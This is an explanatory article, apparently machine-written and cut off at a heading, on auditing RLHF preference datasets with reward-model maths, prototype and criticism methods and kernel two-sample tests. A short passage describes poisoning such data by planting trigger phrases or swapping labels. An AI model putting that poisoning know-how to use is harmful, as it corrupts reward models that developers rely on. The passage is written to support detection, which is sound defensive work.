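# Finding unrepresentative and anomalous examples in human preference datasets before reward modeling

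## What a preference dataset is and what can be wrong with it

A human preference dataset records people's choices between AI responses. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. Developers of chat assistants use this data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgments replace a written rule for what counts as a good answer. They first train a reward model on the pairs to give any response a numerical score, then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores.

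Faults in the pairs can therefore affect how the assistant behaves. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores, and the assistant will ramble. An audit is any inspection of the pairs before the developer trains the final reward model, and it may include training a trial model. Auditors look for kinds of pairs that are missing or too common, and for individual pairs that should not be in the dataset.

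### Collecting the pairs

In the most common setup, an annotator chats with a model, sees two responses at each turn and picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset this way, mostly with US crowdworkers. In about 118,000 comparisons, workers picked the more helpful response. In another 44,000 or so, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so anyone training for harmlessness has to reverse those choices. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

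Preference labels are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations in English with 21 language models, and many of the conversations were about values or controversies. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. In later turns, both responses came from the top-rated model. Researchers convert these ratings into preference pairs in different ways. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) drew 57,900 pairs from PRISM. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared only the best-rated response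 with the worst-rated one to study what people prefer, and counted the rest as ties.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A single model wrote all four candidate responses at each turn. The model was instructed to make the candidates reflect diverse values, except that one of the four at the first turn was its default answer.

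LMArena is a public website that launched as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Visitors write a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site had gathered about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and over 3 million a year later. It exists to rank models, so the use of its data for training is a by-product.

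### Fitting a reward model

A typical reward model is a language model with one small layer added, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Give every item a positive strength, and let the chance that one item beats another be its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score s, then for responses A and B to the same prompt

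P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(s_rejected − s_chosen)).

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the label favors A and 1.31 if the annotator clicked B by mistake. The label's effect on the model depends on the slope of the loss. The size of that slope is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.27 with the right label and 0.73 with the wrong one. The wrong label therefore has 2.7 times the effect of the right one, and at a gap of 3 it would have about 20 times the effect, so mistakes on easy comparisons affect the model most.

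The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So the pairs carry no information about whether either response was good.

A reward model also represents disagreement among annotators as a gap in reward. If seven people in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, whether the other three made mistakes or wanted something else. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these cases as label noise and preference ambiguity, but the loss is the same for both.

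Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect. If response A should win 80% of the time and annotators flip a random fifth of the labels, A still wins 68% of the time, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 without changing sign. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. With enough data, random flips at any rate below one half preserve that order, but errors that systematically favor one kind of response can reverse it.

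### Three distributions and three faults

Movva and colleagues split the process behind a preference dataset into three steps, each with its own probability distribution:

Pr(prompt, A, B, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(A, B | prompt) × Pr(label | A, B, prompt).

Someone writes a prompt, one or more models generate two responses, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. The differences between the two responses determine which preferences we can learn from the data, and the labels show which of those preferences people have.

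A coverage gap is a kind of prompt, response difference or annotator that matters in use but is rare or absent in the data. PRISM, for example, has almost no prompts in languages other than English. Gaps can also occur among annotators. Early in the HH-RLHF work, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data.

Gaps in the responses are easier to overlook. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that speaks to their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model never offers both, annotators can't choose between them, and collecting more labels would not help. They measured this gap on everyday prompts, using another language model as judge. Averaged over 21 models, only 15% of four-response sets contained at least one answer that leaned toward traditional values. When they asked for four responses with diverse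 values, the figure rose to 60%.

They also tested what the gap costs. A judge model relabeled PRISM's responses so that the label always favored one particular set of values, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the result. The models hardly moved toward those values, with win rates against the original model close to chance. With diverse responses to the same prompts, win rates reached about 70–90%. The same judge supplied the labels both times, so the responses must account for the difference. (It also graded the outcome, which makes the exact percentages less certain than the contrast.)

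An annotator artifact is a pattern in the labels that comes from who labeled or how the labels were collected, rather than from response quality. It belongs to the third distribution. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing broken links, presumably because few workers clicked on them.

The date a label was collected can also create an artifact. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (the mean share was 17.1%), and it also rose within individual voters. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so this drift would have little effect on chosen-or-rejected labels from that year, but it would affect labels that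 rate a single response as acceptable or unacceptable.

A poisoned item is a preference pair that someone altered or inserted on purpose to change what the model learns. An attacker can act at any of the three steps, by planting prompts that contain a rare phrase, writing the responses, or swapping labels on ordinary pairs. A swapped label looks the same whether it came from an attacker or a tired worker, so only a pattern across many pairs might reveal the attack.

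### Unusual, mislabeled, influential, harmful

These four words describe different properties of a pair, and a detector that measures one may barely detect the others. The example pairs here are invented.

A pair is unusual if it lies far from the rest of the dataset, but there may be nothing wrong with it. For example, a prompt might ask in Esperanto for a rhyming bread recipe, and the annotator might correctly prefer a response that provides one over a response that is gibberish. If the reward model would score the recipe 6 points above the gibberish anyway, the slope of the loss is about 0.002, so the pair barely affects training. Methods that summarize a dataset with a few typical examples (prototypes) and then list the examples those prototypes represent badly (criticisms) tend to return pairs like this.

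A pair is mislabeled if its label differs from the one the annotator would have given with care. For example, a user asks for a name for a gray kitten, one response suggests Ash and the other Smokey, and the annotator prefers Ash but selects Smokey by mistake. Labels on pairs like this vary anyway, so the error doesn't stand out or make the reward model worse.

A pair is influential if leaving it out would noticeably change the trained model. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. For example, a dataset might contain thousands of pairs about refund emails. In one pair, the two drafts read almost alike, but only one keeps the 30-day deadline stated in the prompt, and the annotator picks that draft. If hardly any other pairs differ in such a detail, the way the model scores such details may depend on this one. The pair looks ordinary, is correctly labeled, and improves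 the model. Being unusual and being influential are also different in regression. A point whose inputs lie far from the others has high leverage, meaning the potential to move the fitted line, but it may lie on the line fitted to the other points and leave it unchanged.

A pair is harmful if it pushes the model toward behavior the developer does not want, either alone or together with similar pairs. For example, suppose two answers to a question about sleep are both correct, and the annotator picks the longer one, which is slightly better. If the dataset contains 5,000 more pairs like this, together they push the model toward longer answers. Removing any one pair would change almost nothing, and an auditor who checks them one at a time will pass them all because every label is defensible and no pair stands out.

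### Embeddings and difference vectors

Auditors compare texts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that returns 1,536 numbers per text. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives the pair's difference vector. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, and A's were (0.8, 0.1) and B's were (0.3, 0.5), the difference vector would be (0.5, −0.4). The subtraction mostly cancels what the responses share, such as their topic, leaving their differences. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the difference between the two responses' rewards is the same weighted sum of the difference vector's entries, and Bradley–Terry training becomes ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors.

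Where a fault becomes visible depends on the step that produced it. A missing language or a planted phrase shows up in the prompts, and an auditor who looks only at difference vectors may well miss it. The lack of pairs contrasting religious and secular answers, however, shows up only in the spread of the difference vectors, because the prompts and the individual responses are fine.

A swapped label leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged. If the rejected response's vector is always subtracted from the chosen response's, the swap turns a difference of (0.5, −0.4) into (−0.5, 0.4). This reverses the vector's direction but keeps its length the same, so length can't reveal the swap. A detector has to compare the vector's direction with the usual direction for similar pairs.

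Sometimes that expectation depends on the prompt. A one-line answer suits a trivia question but not a request for an essay, so similar difference vectors can deserve opposite labels. On average, the prompt seems to matter less than one would think. When Movva and colleagues predicted labels from response embeddings alone, they scored 0.717 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised the score only to 0.726. On HH-RLHF the gain was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. They suspect that the prompt adds little because responses often reveal it. They also excluded mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Every method built on such embeddings may therefore miss a wrong label on an arithmetic problem.

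### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each pair a score, and the auditor flags the pairs above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of faulty pairs that end up above it, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound pairs that do. Raising the threshold lowers both or leaves them unchanged. The AUC covers all thresholds at once: it is the chance that the detector ranks a random faulty pair above a random sound one, and 0.5 is guessing. (The scores for predicting labels were AUCs too, with "A won" and "B won" in place of faulty and sound.)

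Whoever has to read the flagged pairs will care more about precision, the share of them that really are faulty. It depends on the base rate b, the share of faulty pairs in the whole dataset:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 1% of them faulty, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 900 faulty pairs and 4,950 sound ones, so its precision is 15%. If 20% of the pairs were faulty, its precision would be 82%, with the same AUC. A detector that does well on a dataset in which researchers corrupted 20% of the labels may therefore be much less precise where faults are rare.

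It is unclear how rare they are in real preference data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.44% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 38.97% in HH-RLHF, and 47.77% in SHP, which draws on Reddit votes. Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, which is probably too strong. They treat each response as an item with its own label, but a preference label only means that one response was better than the other. A decent response that lost to a better one can therefore look mislabeled even if every annotator chose well.

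Agreement between people gives another rough idea of the base rate. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of some 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, but the disagreements include both mistakes and differences of taste, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor. If the true base rate is anywhere from 1% to 40%, the precision of the detector in the example is anywhere from 15% to 92%.

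## Choosing typical examples and the examples they leave out

An auditor can read 200 preference pairs but not 100,000. If the 200 are chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that they will include no examples of a kind that makes up one in a thousand pairs. The auditor can instead choose some pairs to represent the common kinds and use the rest to show kinds that those examples don't represent.

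*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a method that first picks typical examples (prototypes) and then picks examples that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms). Kim and colleagues had collections of images in mind. They worried that people who see only typical examples tend to over-generalize, according to their slides for a talk on the paper.

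### Kernels and the distance between two sets

MMD-critic starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two items as a number. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

where x and y are embeddings, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them, and γ is a positive number that the auditor sets. Two identical items have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls toward 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster.

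The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these similarities into a distance between two sets of items. For a dataset of n items x and a set of m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, the last is the average similarity within the prototypes, and the middle one subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the prototypes were a perfect miniature of the dataset, the three averages would be equal and the distance would be 0. (Statisticians also use the MMD to test whether two separate datasets come from the same distribution.)

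Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs: 80 in group A, 15 in group B, 4 in group C, and one pair that resembles nothing else. Let the similarity be 1 between pairs in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average similarities then depend only on how large a share each group has, and the formula becomes

MMD² = sum over the groups of (share of the data − share of the prototypes)².

### Picking the prototypes

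The average similarity within the dataset doesn't depend on which prototypes we pick. Dropping it and reversing the sign leaves a score to maximize:

J = 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes).

Kim and colleagues' objective therefore has a relevance term, which rewards prototypes that resemble much of the data, and a redundancy term, which penalizes prototypes that resemble each other.

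There are about 75 million ways to choose five pairs out of 100, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search instead of trying them all. At each step it adds the pair that gives the highest J. In the example, a single pair from A scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, while one from B scores −0.7, so the search starts with A. A second pair from A leaves the score at 0.6, and every alternative would lower it. At the third step, adding a pair from B gives a slightly higher score than adding another from A (0.611 against 0.6). Two more from A bring the score to 0.66, so the final five prototypes are four from A and one from B, with an MMD² of 0.0042.

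*Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) classifies this search as a version of kernel herding, which approximates a distribution with a few points. In this version, the points must come from a list of candidates, usually the dataset itself, so an auditor can always read them.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is 0 for an empty set, never falls when an item is added, and is submodular, meaning that an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Kim and colleagues gave conditions on the kernel under which J should meet these requirements, and Szabó (2017) spells them out in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The strictest is that no two different items may have a similarity above 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), if an item's similarity to itself is 1.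 This limit is about 10⁻⁶ for 100 pairs and 10⁻¹⁵ for 100,000 pairs.

A Gaussian kernel can meet this condition if γ is large enough and no two items are identical. But then each pair has almost no similarity to any other, so all sets of prototypes of the same size are about equally good, and it hardly matters that greedy search finds a good one. Even then, the score falls at the first step, from 0 for an empty set to about 2/n − 1 for one prototype. The example also breaks the conditions, since a sixth prototype raises the score to 0.661 and a seventh lowers it to 0.659. The guarantee therefore matters little for an audit, and the reason to use greedy search is that it is simple and seems to work.

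### Picking the criticisms

To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic uses the witness function. At a point x it is

witness(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ),

the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the data are denser around x than the prototypes would suggest, and a negative value means that the prototypes exaggerate that region. In the example, the witness is just a group's share of the data minus its share of the prototypes.

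| Group | Share of the data | Witness with five prototypes | Witness with nine prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Lone pair | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

MMD-critic looks for a large absolute value of the witness function, so with five prototypes it ranks group B first, even though B has one prototype in five, slightly more than its share. Group C has no prototype. An auditor looking for gaps should therefore check the sign and start with the largest positive value. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) defines criticisms this way, choosing the points where the witness function is highest without taking the absolute value.

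The lone pair has a witness of 0.01 because it resembles only itself, one of 100 pairs. An isolated pair in a dataset of n pairs scores about 1/n. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is 0.00001, while a group of 400 similar pairs without a prototype scores 0.004. The witness function can reveal small groups that the prototypes don't represent, but it gives an isolated bad pair almost the lowest score possible for a pair without a prototype. An auditor looking for single bad pairs needs an outlier score, which measures how unusual each pair is.

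This may be less of a loss than it seems. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) applies the idea of criticisms to choosing which images to label next, though it measures how atypical an image is by comparing two trained models. The goal is to find images such as white tigers among yellow ones, or kayaks among ferries. Late in training, the images with the highest atypicality scores were mostly one-offs that had little effect on how well the model generalized.

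The last column of the table shows that the criticisms depend on the prototypes. If the greedy search continues to nine prototypes, it takes seven from A, one from B and one from C. Group C then has far more than its share of the prototypes, and B has the largest positive witness, although the data have not changed. An auditor should probably run the method with different numbers of prototypes and give most attention to groups that keep a positive witness while contributing no prototypes.

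There is one more term. Jitkrittum (2017), in another set of slides with the paper's title, asks what would happen without it, and the example gives an answer. If criticisms were ranked by the absolute witness alone, the first 14 would all come from group B (the fifteenth member is already a prototype). To prevent this, MMD-critic chooses the set of criticisms C that maximizes

sum of |witness(x)| over C + log det K_C,

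where K_C is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Its logarithm is 0 if they have nothing in common and heads toward minus infinity as they become identical. A second criticism from B is then ruled out, and the search takes one pair from B, one from C, and then the lone pair.

The witness and diversity terms are on different scales. Two pairs with a similarity of only 0.3 incur a diversity penalty of 0.094, which is larger than any witness value in the five-prototype column. An isolated pair incurs no penalty, so it can easily be chosen over a second pair from a group that matters more. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of handwritten digits looked like outliers, even though the witness function alone ranks isolated items near the bottom. A real preference dataset may contain thousands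 of isolated pairs with nearly the same witness value, so the choice among them is close to arbitrary. Giving the diversity term a small weight would help.

### Tests on digits and animals

Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes on the USPS collection of handwritten digits. A simple classifier gave each new digit the label of the most similar prototype, so good prototypes should lead to few errors. MMD-critic did as well as or better than two other ways of choosing prototypes, and it did particularly well when there were only a few prototypes. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to read only a small number of examples. But the classifier used only prototypes, so the test did not evaluate criticisms.

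For photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The costume pictures are the kind of example an auditor hopes to find, because they are unusual but there may well be more of them.

Evidence about criticisms comes mainly from a pilot study with people. In each question, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new image belonged to. They saw either all 100 images in each group, a few random images, only prototypes, or prototypes and criticisms. The last three conditions used the same number of images, so the criticisms took the place of some prototypes.

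| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |

The paper lists four participants, but the talk slides list three. The 12.5-point gap between the two best conditions is much smaller than the standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance. The advantage of prototypes over random images is larger, but with so few participants it is also only suggestive. Participants took about 20 seconds longer per question when they also saw criticisms.

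The study also had no control with randomly chosen criticisms, and a reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, pointed out that people might have done just as well with those. Another reviewer objected that the criticism step looks like outlier selection, yet none of the methods it was compared with selects outliers. Kim and colleagues listed a comparison with such methods as future work in their slides. Sorting a new fox into the right group is also a different task from noticing that something is wrong with a dataset. The pilot is a reason to try criticisms in an audit, but it doesn't indicate how many faults they would find.

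### ProtoDash: prototypes with weights

The problem in the 100-pair example arises partly because every prototype counts equally. Five equal prototypes can represent shares of 20%, 40% and so on, but not 15% or 4%. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype its own nonnegative weight. A weighted sum over the prototypes then replaces the plain average in the MMD formula.

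ProtoDash also searches greedily. At each step, it scores every candidate by its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the current prototypes, adds the candidate with the highest score, and refits all the weights. The score is a weighted version of the witness function. ProtoDash uses the score's sign, so it never adds a prototype in a region that already has too much weight.

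In the example, ProtoDash first picks a pair from A and gives it a weight of 0.80. The remaining values are 0.15 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.01 for the lone pair, so it picks those next, in that order, with those weights. These four weighted prototypes reproduce the dataset exactly, whereas five equally weighted ones left a distance of 0.0042. The auditor gets one example of each kind of pair and an estimate of how common that kind is, though real data will not separate into kinds this cleanly.

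Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe criticisms as the examples that have the least weight or lie farthest from the prototypes. These two criteria can select different examples. A prototype chosen late and given a small weight may represent a small group, such as C. The example farthest from all the prototypes is more likely to be a one-off. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used distance from the prototypes to find badly drawn zeros and sevens among handwritten digits.

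ProtoDash also has a guarantee, and it doesn't require the pairs to be almost completely unlike each other. It holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian one. The guaranteed share of the best possible score is 1 − exp(−3cr/4C), where r measures how close the score is to being submodular, and c and C depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Near-duplicates push the smallest eigenvalue toward 0, which pushes the guaranteed share toward 0 as well. Preference datasets often contain several pairs from one conversation, so this guarantee may also be weak.

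ProtoDash did well in tests by Gurumoorthy and colleagues, who developed it. It can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In one experiment, they used it to select 200 of 1,500 handwritten digits to represent a series of test sets in which one digit became increasingly common. When the test set contained only that digit, ProtoDash selected almost nothing else. K-medoids, a clustering method that ignored the test set, did slightly better when all digits were equally common but much worse when they were not.

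In another experiment, ProtoDash chose about 1.5 million of a retailer's regular customers to represent the members of its loyalty program. A model trained on these customers and the members predicted spending better than one trained on all the customers. ProtoDash was more than three times as fast as a version that calculates the exact improvement from adding each candidate, and almost as accurate. An audit could similarly pick the preference pairs that best represent actual users' prompts.

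### Relatives of the method in preference learning

No published study appears to have used MMD-critic or ProtoDash on preference pairs, but some work on preference data uses related ideas for other purposes. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) examines how to choose which comparisons people should label next, and one strategy it tests is picking a diverse set. *AMPO* (2025) groups a model's responses into clusters and trains against the worst-rated response in each, so that rare kinds of bad response still affect training.

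*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (2024) builds prototypes into the reward model, but these are learned averages of embeddings, which an auditor can't read. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how much the scores of two reward models differ. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs by how hard they are to learn. None of these methods is designed to show a person what a preference dataset leaves out.

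The most closely related recent method, *ICLHerd* (Wen and Mou, 2026), selects ordinary training examples for a language model. It starts with a pool of about 5.8 million examples and a small development set that represents the desired skills. It then adds examples greedily, rewarding similarity to the development set and penalizing similarity to examples already selected. This is the same trade-off between relevance and redundancy, and the method handles a pool large enough to show that this kind of greedy search is feasible for any public preference dataset. *ICLHerd* also reports that random selection is a strong baseline, so more sophisticated selection may not help much.

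### What to compare in a preference pair

The kernel needs an embedding for each pair, and there are at least three reasonable choices. They reveal different faults.

When the method is applied to prompt embeddings, the groups are topics, languages and kinds of request. If a dataset contains 300 prompts in Spanish among 100,000 in English, the Spanish ones may form a small group with a positive witness. Prompts containing a planted phrase might also form a group if there are many of them and the phrase noticeably changes their embeddings. But the method compares a dataset with a summary of itself, so if the dataset has no prompts in Swahili, the method has none to select as criticisms. Finding that gap requires a separate reference set.

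With difference vectors, the groups are ways two responses can differ, such as in length, tone or religious outlook. If only a few pairs contrast a religious answer with a secular one, those pairs could appear among the criticisms. If we ignore the label, the order of subtraction is arbitrary, so the same contrast can appear as v or −v. The kernel should treat the two as equivalent, for example by averaging k(u, v) and k(u, −v).

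The third choice is to subtract the rejected response from the chosen one. The groups are then preferences, such as choosing the warmer answer over the colder one. Suppose 900 pairs in a large dataset offer that contrast, and annotators chose the warmer answer in 860 of them. The other 40 point the opposite way and form a small group. Perhaps one annotator misread the instructions, or some people like colder answers. The criticisms can only flag these pairs for the auditor, and someone has to read them to decide. A single swapped label would still score about 1/n.

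Pairs with nearly identical responses are a problem for this third choice. If γ is 1, the difference vector (0.5, −0.4) and its reverse have a similarity of only 0.19. For (0.05, −0.04) and its reverse, the similarity is 0.98, so swapping the label hardly changes the pair's position. We could scale all the vectors to the same length, but when two responses barely differ, the direction of the difference may be mostly noise.

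An auditor can also combine two kernels. Multiplying a prompt kernel by a difference kernel makes two pairs similar only if both their prompts and their differences are similar. This could separate a preference for short answers to trivia questions from a preference for short essays, but it also makes the groups smaller and harder to detect. Adding the kernels is more lenient, because a match on either one raises the similarity. Wen and Mou use a weighted sum of two kernels, one based on the model's internal states and the other on its gradients.

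None of the three embeddings encodes who labeled a pair. Kim and colleagues tried a kernel on the digits that sets the similarity between items with different class labels to 0. An auditor could do the same for pairs from different annotators, so that one person's pairs never represent another's. An annotator who contributed only a few pairs would then also form a small group.

Faults that affect much of the data, however, end up among the prototypes. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, the longer answer will have won in a typical pair, and the criticisms may well include the pairs in which a short answer won on merit. An auditor who reads only the criticisms and removes whatever looks odd could make the length bias worse, so the prototypes deserve at least as careful a reading.

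### Kernel width and cost

The results also depend on γ, which sets how close two preference pairs have to be to count as similar. Suppose all the embeddings have length 1, and that two closely related preference pairs have a cosine of 0.9 while two barely related ones have a cosine of 0.3. If γ is 3, the similarities are 0.55 and 0.015, which is a useful contrast. If γ is 0.1, they are 0.98 and 0.87, so all preference pairs look similar and the witness is close to 0 everywhere. If γ is 100, both similarities are practically 0, so each preference pair forms its own group and all those that aren't prototypes have the same witness of 1/n.

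Wen and Mou describe a similar trade-off for their own kernel, exp(κ × cosine), which for unit-length embeddings is the Gaussian kernel with κ = 2γ, apart from a constant factor. A large κ selects examples close to individual items in the development set, while a small κ selects examples close to the set's average, which may not resemble any of its items. They choose κ by putting samples of the selected data into a language model's prompt and measuring how well the model then predicts the development set. Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose their kernel width by cross-validation.

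Both approaches need a task that measures success, and an auditor exploring a dataset for unknown gaps doesn't have one. The auditor can at least check by hand whether a few dozen pairs of examples get high similarity when they look alike and low similarity when they are unrelated, then repeat the analysis with several widths.

Small groups are harder to find in real data than in the example, because unrelated pairs never have a similarity of exactly 0. If their average similarity is 0.015, every witness value contains two background averages of about that size, one from the data and one from the prototypes, which cancel only roughly. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the 40 that favored the colder answer contribute 0.0004. A 3% difference between the background averages is about 0.00045, which is enough to hide them.

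The number of steps needed to compare every pair with every other grows with the square of the dataset's size. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* warns that this can become prohibitive for very large datasets. For 100,000 pairs there are 10 billion similarities, which would fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. They don't all have to be stored, because the search for prototypes only needs each pair's average similarity to the dataset and its similarities to the prototypes chosen so far. A modern graphics processor can compute 10 billion similarities between embeddings in seconds. The 3 million votes from LMArena would require 900 times as many, which is still manageable.

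It takes less work to estimate the averages from a random sample of, say, 2,000 pairs. For a group that makes up 4% of the data, the estimate would typically be off by less than half a percentage point. But a group that makes up one in a thousand pairs would have only two members in the sample on average, and quite often none.

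## Comparing a dataset with the population it should represent

To find a topic that a dataset lacks entirely, an auditor needs to compare the dataset with a reference set of trusted or target data. For a chat assistant, this might be 5,000 prompts that users sent to the deployed assistant. Logged traffic usually has one response per prompt and no preference label, so at first the auditor can compare only the prompts. If the auditor then generates two responses to each prompt with the current assistant, the difference vectors between them show what kinds of choices the reward model will face.

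Suppose 80% of a dataset's prompts ask for everyday advice, 15% are about coding, 5% are about health, and none are about law. In use, the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The simplest measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20.

A fifth of the dataset would have to change topic to match the mix of topics in the traffic. This comparison requires someone to define the topics first, and it doesn't detect differences within a topic.

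### The MMD permutation test

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), used earlier to measure how well prototypes represent a dataset, can also be used to compare a dataset with a reference set, directly from their embeddings. If similarity is 1 for pairs within the same topic and 0 for all other pairs, the squared MMD in the example is 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.055.

It is hard to say whether that value is large, because squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out. If different topics had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0, the same shares would give a squared MMD of 0.0055.

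*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses the MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. A common way to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance is to shuffle the data. The auditor pools the two sets, randomly divides the items into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. After 999 shuffles, the auditor counts those with an MMD at least as large as the original, adds one, and divides by 1,000 to get the p-value. With 1,000 prompts from each source in the example, the shuffled values would average about 0.001, so 0.055 is clearly too large to be explained by chance.

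If both sets come from the same distribution, items are interchangeable between them, so the original MMD is no more likely to be extreme than a shuffled one. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) adds that this still holds with a random selection of shuffles instead of all of them.

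The guarantee assumes that the items are independent, but preference pairs often aren't, because one conversation can supply several pairs and one annotator can supply thousands. Keeping each conversation's or annotator's pairs together when shuffling would be safer, though it leaves fewer independent units.

The auditor computes the similarities only once but has to add them up again for each shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version without shuffles that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power, the chance of detecting a real difference. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) keeps the shuffles and saves time by approximating the kernel.

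The choice of kernel also limits what the test can find. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. A Gaussian kernel can detect any difference in principle, but with a badly chosen width, the test may need far more data than the auditor has.

To find the items responsible, the auditor can use the witness function again, now defined as an item's average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the reference set. It is +0.20 for everyday advice, −0.05 for coding and for health, and −0.10 for law. An auditor who read the reference prompts in order from the lowest value would see the law questions first.

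### Wasserstein distance

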